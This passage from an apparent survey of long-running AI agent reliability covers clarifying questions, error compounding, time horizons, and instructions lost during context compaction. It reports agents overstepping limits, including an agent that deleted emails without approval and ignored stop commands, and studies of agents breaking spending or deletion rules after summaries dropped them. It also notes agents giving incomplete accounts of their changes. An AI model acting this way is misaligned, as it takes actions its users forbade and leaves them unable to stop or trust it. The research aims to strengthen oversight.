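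Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with three other methods on short programming problems, with a limit of five questions. One of those methods was Ask-or-Assume, by Edwards and Schuster, in which a second agent reviews the first agent's next step and can call for a question. The figures are averages over four models, including GPT-5.5.

| Method | How it decides to ask | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
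| Direct prompting | The model decides for itself | 42% | 19% |
| Ask-or-Assume | A second agent reviews the next action | 33% | 24% |
| ClarifyGPT | Several programs from the same request behave differently | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | Two answers to the question lead to different behaviour | 45% | 38% |

With GPT-5.5, CONTRA found more than twice as many gaps to ask about as direct prompting did, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. The model had probably filled many of these gaps correctly by guessing. CONTRA also takes time, because it writes and runs six programs to check each candidate, so it makes most sense where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

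Models can also be trained to ask. Training that rewards only completed tasks rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-chosen question. Trinh and colleagues instead gave Qwen3 32B a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than which database details are often missing.

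Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) also rewarded questions that users can answer. A person who reports a bug can usually share the error message but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run. Their small model, CLARITI, asked questions on behalf of a separate coding agent. The agent solved 22.4% of 250 software problems when details were missing and no questions were asked, and 41.6% when it had the full description. With an average of three questions from CLARITI, it solved 36.8%, about the same as the 35.6% it solved with five questions from GPT-5. CLARITI used a larger share of its questions to ask about error messages and other signs of what had gone wrong, and such questions had the strongest link with success.

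When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. But the share of answerable questions had fallen only from 37% to 34%, and questions from the smaller GPT-5 Nano, which were answerable just as often, still raised success to 29.6%. Lower answerability is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in success.

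All these studies used simulated users who replied immediately and, in most cases, knew exactly what the request had left out. Real users may answer late, misremember a rule or realize they never decided the point. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them and sent back about one in eight for revision. Roughly half of those sent back contained an error.

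### When nobody can answer

If the user is asleep or unreachable, the agent can still limit the damage from a wrong guess. It can first finish the parts that don't depend on the missing fact. For the rest, it can choose the most likely reading and keep that choice easy to change, for example by storing the quarter's start date in one place that every query reads from. If a second version takes little extra work, it can produce both. It should leave steps it can't reverse, such as sending the report to clients or overwriting last quarter's figures, until the user replies.

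Suppose an agent has to guess which dates to use and has a 30% chance of being wrong. Correcting wrong dates takes two hours if the agent has typed them into thirty separate steps, but ten minutes if they sit in one setting. Using one setting therefore cuts the expected correction time from 36 minutes to three. That is less than the five minutes it takes to answer a question, so an agent that keeps the dates in one setting could reasonably go ahead without asking, even if the user were available.

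The agent should also give the user a written list of its assumptions. For each one, it should explain what the request left open, what it chose and what else the user might have meant. For the sales report, it could write: "You did not say which first quarter you meant. I used April to June, following the fiscal calendar in the database. If you meant January to March, you can change the start date in the settings file and run the report again."

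Agents rarely write such entries unprompted. Fang and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code that lists the decisions behind a finished change, and tested it on 40 small programming tasks. With the add-on, the share of the agent's reported decisions that included all three elements rose from 2.9% to 46.3%. The add-on also has a second model examine the request and the code without seeing the agent's own account. Of the 262 decisions on the combined lists, 116 came from the second model and were missing from the agent's account. The study did not measure whether users caught more mistakes as a result.

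In one demonstration, a developer asked an agent to add support for Brotli, a format for compressing web pages, and the agent reported that it had finished. The add-on's list showed that the program now offered to accept every format that one of its libraries could handle, not just Brotli, and that it still allowed older versions of that library that lacked Brotli support. The coding cost $0.47, and the list and a test of one decision added $0.23.

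## How one mistake leads to more

Even an agent that asks good questions will take some wrong steps during a long job. The simplest way to estimate how many runs this affects is to give every step the same chance of being wrong, whatever came before it. At 3% per step, the chance that a run of 28 steps contains no wrong step is

0.97²⁸ ≈ 0.43

In software repair, Rahman and colleagues found that runs averaged 28 steps and that a correct step was followed by a wrong one 3.0% of the time. At that rate, about 5% of 100-step runs and 0.2% of 200-step runs would have no wrong steps.

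### The argument that long runs must fail

If a single wrong step ruins the result, these numbers mean that agents will fail almost every job that is long enough. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this argument assumes the chance of a correct step stays the same throughout the run and the agent never repairs a mistake. They note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

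Under these assumptions, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* can finish a task of *H* steps with probability *s*, where

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that gets 3% of steps wrong has an even chance of finishing about 23 steps. At 1% wrong, the number rises to 69, and at 0.1%, to 693. The formula therefore also supports Sinha and colleagues' more optimistic conclusion that a model's accuracy on short questions can seem to level off while the length of the jobs it can finish keeps growing quickly.

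Critics of the argument mostly reject the second assumption, because agents can notice mistakes and repair them. If an agent repaired 80% of its wrong steps, only 0.6% of steps would do lasting damage, and it would finish 84% of 28-step runs and 30% of 200-step runs. But the first assumption may be wrong too. If one mistake makes the next more likely, the agent would finish fewer long runs than these figures suggest. Whether long runs fail depends on which effect is larger, so both effects have to be measured.

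### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer, using a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR records how long human experts take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

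The 50% horizon has grown rapidly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had too few long tasks for a more precise estimate. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

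The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that the figures for GPT-5 in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. If GPT-5's ratio also held for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 working hours, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours, though this is only an extrapolation from an older model.

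The shorter horizon is more relevant for unsupervised work. A 50% chance of success may be enough when the user can quickly see whether the job worked and run it again if it didn't. But a user who takes the result on trust needs a much higher success rate, especially if other work depends on it.

METR's figures also come from unusually clear tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Real work usually draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. The time horizons therefore mostly measure how agents perform when instructions leave little out, and agents would probably fail more often if given a vague request for a job of the same length.

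*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style 80% horizons, estimated from models' general benchmark scores, with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. The METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Missing context may explain part of this gap, but work inside AI companies differs from benchmarks in many other ways.

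### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for why success falls with length. For every minute that a person would need for the task, the agent runs the same small risk of failing. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of one workday therefore has a 25% chance of completing a task that takes a person two workdays.

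If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. The measured 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. The people in METR's study did better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than a fifth succeeded on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant risk would predict 0.4%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, though the pattern could come from pooling people with different levels of skill.

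In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, revised his view after another researcher reanalysed the data. That analysis adds a parameter *k* for how the risk changes during a task:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t* / *T*₅₀)^*k*)

The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, usually around 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37. A *k* below 1 considerably changes the horizons for high reliability. The table compares constant and falling risk for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

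| Success rate needed | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

The 99% row shows how uncertain estimates of near-perfect reliability are. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-risk curve, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

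The risk of failure can fall as an agent works even if the agent doesn't become more careful. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and agents tend to fail those early, so the tasks still in progress later are mostly the easy ones. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where trying again helps.

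*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures an opponent's strength. In the simplest version, the chance of success is *T*₅₀ / (*T*₅₀ + *t*), where *t* is the task's length and *T*₅₀ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon). The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon. This fits the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without assuming that a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, so we can't conclude from the shape of METR's curve that agents fail through accumulated mistakes.

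Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with length only among tasks shorter or longer than that. This pattern is hard to explain if every minute adds the same risk of error.

Wang and colleagues found a different pattern when they lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks into one. In some domains, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle the first additions, but beyond a certain point their success rates dropped abruptly, whereas a constant risk of failure would cause the largest losses at the start. The drop came after very few additions in web tasks, and later in database and operating-system tasks. It may have been so sudden because joining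 tasks makes planning harder as well as adding steps.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

Success rates alone can't show whether one mistake causes another. Sinha and colleagues tested this directly with a task that supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed, so the model only had to carry out the steps. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "river" for −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7.

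Five of the seven models in the main experiment made no errors on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so old mistakes did not automatically lower later scores.

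The two likely causes were the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes already in it, which might have led the models to make more. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the conversation history with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history had no errors, so length mattered. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this second effect "self-conditioning". They suggest that it occurs because models learn to continue a text in the way that seems most likely, and another error is a likely continuation of a text full of errors.

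The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were almost perfect on turn 100 when the earlier turns were correct, but they still did worse when those turns contained errors.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, were an exception. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier totals were right or wrong. Training on successful results may have made them less inclined to imitate what came before. The setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, and in the reasoning the researchers read, the models did not refer back to previous turns. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up more than 1,000 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 432.

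Deleting the earlier turns helped the models that did not reason. This worked because the model needed only the latest total, but at step 100, an agent writing a sales report may still need an instruction from its first message. The experiment also repeats one small operation, whereas agents choose among many kinds of action. It shows that visible mistakes can cause new ones in some 2025 models, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real jobs, or that reasoning models are safe from other ways mistakes spread.

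### Wrong steps in real agent runs

Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 full agent runs, including some by reasoning models such as GPT-5, and released a selection as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The full collection contains 1,851 runs on command-line tasks (which they call computer use), 565 on software repair and 102 on the analysis of biological data. The longest runs had 200 steps.

A step counted as wrong if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. Merely reading a file did not count. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled their disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the first two scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. For software repair and computer use, the researchers also took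 labels for the remaining steps from existing collections, then checked and standardised them.

A step was more likely to be wrong when the step before it was wrong. In software repair, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

It might seem that a run with such high rates would soon consist mostly of wrong steps. A two-state chain, in which the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous one was wrong, shows why it doesn't. Let *a* be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, *b* the chance after a wrong one, and *w* the long-run share of wrong steps. Every wrong step follows either a correct step or a wrong one, so

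*w* = *a*(1 − *w*) + *bw*, which gives *w* = *a* / (1 − *b* + *a*)

| | Software repair | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (*a*) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step (*b*) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps (*w*) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps in the labelled runs | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average number of wrong steps in a row, 1 / (1 − *b*) | 1.7 | 2.4 |

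Wrong steps come in short bursts, after which the agent usually takes a correct step again. The calculated and actual shares match closely, as expected, since both come from the same labels. For a given number of wrong steps, more runs are free of errors when the wrong steps come in bursts. If 4.8% of steps were wrong at random, only 25% of 28-step runs would be free of errors, compared with 43% in the chain.

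The chain leaves out what seem to be large differences between tasks. At the computer-use rates, only about one in six runs of average length (33 steps) would contain no wrong step. In fact, 55% of the computer-use runs had none, and the other 829 averaged 7.5 each. Differences in run length explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. On a hard task, an agent is more likely to take a wrong step whether or not it has just taken one. The jump from 5.3% to 58.1% therefore measures how strongly wrong steps cluster, and only part of it may be due to one mistake causing the next. Sinha and colleagues could isolate the effect of earlier mistakes because they planted the mistakes themselves, but their task was much simpler.

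### Correct steps on a false premise

The share of wrong steps can be low even when nearly all of the work is wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a database agent builds a table early on without excluding deleted records. It then bases every later analysis on that table, so all the results are too high.

If this happens at step three of a 30-step sales report, the remaining 27 steps may contain no new mistakes. The agent adds up the rows correctly, calculates growth correctly and draws accurate charts of the numbers it has. Someone who judges each step on the evidence available at that point will mark only one of the 30 as wrong. But every figure that depends on the table is wrong, and the agent has no reason to doubt them unless something makes it look at the deleted records again.

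In the two-state chain, a wrong step raises the chance of further wrong steps only briefly. In software repair, the chance of a wrong step is 40% one step after a mistake, about 10% after three steps and 5.5% after five, which is close to the long-run average. A faulty table, however, affects the work for as long as the agent uses it.

Rahman and colleagues found signs that early mistakes lead to later ones. An AI judge sorted the wrong steps into new mistakes and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of wrong steps in the first third of a run but only 39% in the last third. Most invalid commands and pointlessly repeated actions were consequences of earlier mistakes, while most reasoning errors were new. When an agent keeps repeating a failing command, the cause may therefore lie several steps back, for example in a false belief about which software is installed.

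### Recovery and feedback

An agent can make a mistake and still solve the task. Rahman and colleagues found that this happened in 30.5% of runs with a mistake, and they counted those runs as recovered. The recovery rate was 72% in software repair and 19% in computer use. Science runs rarely recovered, but there were few of them. In some recovered runs, the agent may not have repaired the mistake, since it can also succeed when the mistake doesn't affect the result.

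Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether an agent recovered from it. Within each domain, recovery rates were within two percentage points of each other whether or not the agent had noticed. In software repair, an AI judge found that agents' reasoning overlooked the first mistake in about three quarters of cases, yet they usually solved the task. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but usually failed. Pooling the domains would make noticing look harmful, because agents noticed mistakes most often in computer use, where recovery was rare for other reasons.

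The researchers attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. In software repair, a failing test or an error message shows that something is wrong, and a passing test confirms the repair. Command-line tasks often have no such check, so an agent may suspect a problem but be unable to tell whether its fix worked. When there was no error message or other visible sign, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

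This explanation is plausible, but the study compared different kinds of task and did not add or remove tests within one kind. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and the differences between domains "directional". The pattern appeared under all four harnesses they examined, and the differences between harnesses corresponded to the tasks each had run.

For the sales report, a user could supply similar feedback by giving the agent a figure to check its work against, such as the finance team's total for the quarter. If the agent had included deleted orders, its total would be too high. The totals would also differ if it had misread "first quarter", unless the two quarters had similar sales. The check wouldn't catch a mistake that leaves the total unchanged, such as assigning orders to the wrong region.

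### Failures with no turning point

Many runs failed even though the annotators found no first mistake.

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake found | 343 | 779 |
| No first mistake found | 808 | 588 |

Rahman and colleagues describe the failures in these 588 runs, 43% of all failures, as building up gradually. The share was 50% in software repair, 43% in computer use and 28% in science. In such runs, several weak decisions may add up to a failure although none is clearly wrong. The findings on recovery exclude these runs because they have no first mistake to recover from.

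Some of the 588 runs may instead have failed because they missed an unstated requirement. The labels don't count reasonable silent assumptions as mistakes, so such a run could fail without any step being labeled a mistake. The study can't show how many runs failed this way because it did not vary the clarity of the instructions.

For the same reason, its figures don't show whether mistakes spread further after a vague request than after a clear one. They probably do, because a wrong guess seldom triggers an error message. Testing this would require running the same tasks with complete and incomplete instructions and labelling every step. The labels would also have to mark steps that were reasonable but based on a wrong guess.

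## Keeping the original instructions in force during a long run

An agent that starts with a complete request may no longer follow it two hundred steps later. Suppose the request for the sales report forbids any change to the database. The rule may still be in the text the model reads but have less influence than the thousands of lines added since. The harness may have replaced the early messages with a summary that omits the rule. Or the user may have changed the request midway, while the agent keeps working on the old version. OpenAI has reported that its models retain instructions less well on long runs.

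### Rules that later text outweighs

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models eight formatting rules near the start of a scripted search for a software fault. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five banned something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the models had to write a long report. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number. The conversations stayed below about 35,000 tokens, so the model could still read the rules.

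Gamage had results for individual rules from only four models. Three showed this pattern, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly every rule at every length. Models might follow a ban on deleting files for longer than a ban on bullet points, which they use out of habit. Still, checking that a report contains everything requested won't show whether the agent also did something forbidden.

Agents can also overlook a detail when they get no error message about it. In *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 agents played a survival game for seven hours under the same harness. They usually recovered from problems the game reported. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some, and every agent whose building site was rejected eventually chose a valid one, although the game rejected MiMo-v2.6-Pro's choices 468 times first.

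A shelter in the game had 37 pieces, which the game counted. The guide page on the shelter also explained how to fit a door lock, which took only two units of wood and one of stone. Five agents finished the shelter. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder then fitted the lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra turned to other activities once the count reached 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that these two overlooked the lock because the counter kept them focused on the shelter and the lock had no counter. However, this was a single run, and the two agents may have decided against the lock, since nobody had told them to fit one.

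### Rules that summaries leave out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a run nears that limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary mostly covers the state of the task and the next steps, so it can easily omit an instruction that applies to the whole run.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete or archive, and to wait for her approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent tried to delete emails anyway and ignored repeated commands to stop. Yue explained, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

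Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in two of the 25 sessions whose summaries included the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries omitted it (37%). Restating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Some may have remained because a summary could also change the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

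Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on nine tasks. In each session, the model received a rule, such as a $100 spending limit, continued with other work, and was then asked to do something the rule forbade. With the full history available, no model broke a rule. After the history was compacted once, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When they had never received a rule, they took the same actions in 47% of sessions.

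Compaction most affected rules specific to an organisation, raising violations by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as wiping a live database. The model that wrote the summary affected violations more than the model that acted on it. In a test with the organisation's rules, GLM-5.1 broke 7% of them when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which probably raised the violation rates. In a separate test, violations fell from 28% to 7% when the word limit rose from 15 to 300.

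A long run may need several compactions. *CliffCompaction* (2026) explains that harnesses commonly fold the old summary into the new one, so later summaries are summaries of summaries. In Chen's tests, violations reached 78% after four rounds. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 retained 53% of safety rules after one round and 10% by the fifth, even when instructed to keep them.

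Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive summarisation by changing how they state it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, labelling a rule as an important constraint raised its chance of surviving from 24% to 38%. Rules also survived more often if the user stated them late or repeated them. But no summariser kept more than 28.6% of the 126 rules that people had written in real software requests.

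### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, May 2025) showed that models do worse when they receive a task gradually. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long the boy needs to get ready, then adds at most one fact per message.

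Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower with the split version than with the original instruction. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces in one message. The results also became much less predictable. Over ten attempts at each task, the score of a good attempt (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points.

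Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on those answers after new facts arrived. For example, a model that hasn't been told about the melting might answer three hours. The correct answer is five hours, but once the model learns about the melting, it may try to adjust its first answer instead of starting again.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of these tasks and tested newer models. The table gives accuracy first with the whole task in one message, then with the task in pieces. The first row comes from the 2025 study.

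| Model | Code | Database queries | Tool use | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97% → 73% | 93% → 46% | 95% → 63% | 92% → 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% | 95% → 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% | 95% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% → 99% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% | 97% → 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% | 98% → 56% |

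The newer models lost much less accuracy on code but did not improve similarly on the other tasks. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is rough because the 2025 study accepted a correct answer at any turn, while the later one scored only the last turn. Five of the eight models in the later study also scored 42 or 43% on database queries, so something about those tasks or their scoring may have limited the models' results.

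Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on its own behaviour with complete tasks, which raised its accuracy on split tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### Requests that change

Users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, put models through six changes before the final version of a request. GPT-5.5's accuracy on maths problems fell from 99% to 80.5%. Its success rate on 50 software repair tasks fell less, from 86% when it received only the final request to 80% with the changes. Switching to a related task generally did more harm than adding or changing a detail.

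Even an idea that the user rejects can mislead a model. Suppose the user suggests calendar quarters for the sales report, then decides to keep fiscal quarters. The task hasn't changed, but in tests by Chen and colleagues, a rejected suggestion of this kind lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Two neutral clarifications lowered it by 4.4 points, so roughly 3.6 points of the drop came from the suggestion itself.

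Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, studied such leftovers with a benchmark called IntentFlux. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements, then asks for the result. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade. On 125 tasks at the hardest level, Claude Opus 4.7 produced fully correct results 59% of the time when it received the final request directly, but 18% when the requirements changed along the way. GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%. Even the higher figures are low because about a third of the tasks asked for summaries or descriptions of data, which rarely earn full marks.

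Conversation length explains little of the drop in score. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.78 with one complete message, 0.73 in a long conversation where nothing changed, and 0.47 in an equally long conversation with changes.

Zhang and colleagues then added StateForge, a system that keeps an explicit list of the user's current requirements. After each message, a second model updates the list, deleting requirements the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on them. The agent sees the list just before the newest message. In a separate test, StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfect list raised it to 0.55, still far below 0.78, so the old conversation seems to interfere even when the agent has the correct requirements. Two harnesses that only summarised the history scored 0.35 and 0.39.

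The record's special structure may not matter much. When the researchers repeated the test, a plain recap with the same computing budget scored 0.44 and StateForge scored 0.43, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### A requirements file

A user can keep the current requirements in a short file outside the conversation and have the harness insert the file after every compaction. For the sales report, the file would list each point of the full request on its own line, including the ban on changing the database and what counts as finished.

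There is good evidence for inserting rules this way. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy lasting rules from the user's messages into a register, and they attached this register to each summary. It kept 90 to 95% of the rules. When a model chose between an action that followed a rule and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93 to 96% of the time with the register and about 54% of the time with the summary alone. Chen inserted the exact rule after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero, and agents still completed 99% of permitted requests.

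In both studies, the harness supplied the rules automatically. Neither tested a file that the agent has to remember to open, and the failed TiGanEval runs showed that agents can ignore a documented rule. The system message, a set of standing instructions that many harnesses do not compact, is therefore a better place for the most important rules. Rules placed there lost none of their effect in Chen's tests.

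When a requirement changes, the user should replace the old line rather than add a correction below it. The results on rejected suggestions support this, though nobody has tested it in requirements files.

### Rereading at set points

The agent should see the file again after each compaction, before any action it cannot undo, and before it declares the work finished. Studies of reminders support rereading in general, but they haven't tested this schedule. Gamage reports that repeating the rules in time restores compliance. Mistral Large 3 is estimated to start breaking the bullet-point rule more than half the time at about turn 11, with a range from 5 to 17, so no single interval will suit every model and rule.

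Repeating instructions usually recovers only part of the lost accuracy. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o scored 93% on four kinds of task with the original instruction and 59% when the instruction was split across messages. Its score rose to 65% when each message repeated all the earlier ones, and to 77% when a final message restated everything. Tack and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on database queries. Restating the current request at every turn raised its accuracy after task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single complete request.

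If the request has changed many times, it may be better to write out the current version in full and start a new session with it and the files produced so far. In all these studies, models did better with one complete message. However, the studies used complete tasks rather than half-finished ones, and a new session could lose useful knowledge the agent never wrote down.

### Assumption logs and counters

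The agent can start its list of assumptions for the user early and keep it as a separate log, so that a later summary doesn't present them as the user's requirements. During the run, each entry should also name the work that depends on the assumption:

> Assumed: returns count in the quarter of the original sale. Not confirmed. Used in: regional totals, growth chart.

If the user later chooses the other rule, the agent can tell which parts to redo. No study cited here tested whether such a log keeps an agent following its original instructions over a long run. The best argument for it is indirect. Models tend to hold on to early assumptions, and StateForge, which also separates stated requirements from derived conclusions, improved results, though its tests didn't measure the effect of that separation on its own.

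Small side tasks can have their own counters next to the main task's counter, for example "regions 12 of 12, returns checked 0 of 1, disagreements listed 0 of 1". An agent that has finished all the regions would still see two open items. The only evidence that this helps is the observation about the door lock in ASIWorld, and nobody has compared runs with and without such counters. They are very easy to add, but the agent should update a counter only after checking the work, since a wrong count could make it stop early.

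## Limiting damage to documents and code

An agent can remember every instruction and still damage the files it works on. Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder the regions in a sales report, and the agent retypes the whole report to do it. The regions are now in the right order, but a figure two pages later has changed from 1,340 to 1,430. The user didn't ask for any change to that page, so they have no reason to reread it.

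### Edits paired with their inverses

Measuring such damage normally requires a correct version of every edited file. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this requirement by pairing each edit with its inverse. A model changes a document and then, in a separate session with no memory of the first, follows an instruction to reverse the change. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference in content counts as damage.

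The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. It contains 310 sets of real documents. Each set has 2,000 to 5,000 tokens of material to edit and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model doesn't need. Each set also has usually five to ten pairs of edits.

One set contains the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one pair of edits, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it drops a payment while splitting or changes an amount while merging, the final ledger won't match the original. Other edits convert the amounts to euros or sort the entries by who received the reimbursement. The files the model doesn't need include the club's reimbursement policy.

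Comparing the text character by character would penalise harmless differences, so the researchers wrote a program for each domain that extracts the content and scores how much of it survived. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't change the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. General-purpose measures were poor substitutes. When two documents had similar lengths, GPT 5.4's rating of how well they matched explained less than a quarter of the variation in these scores.

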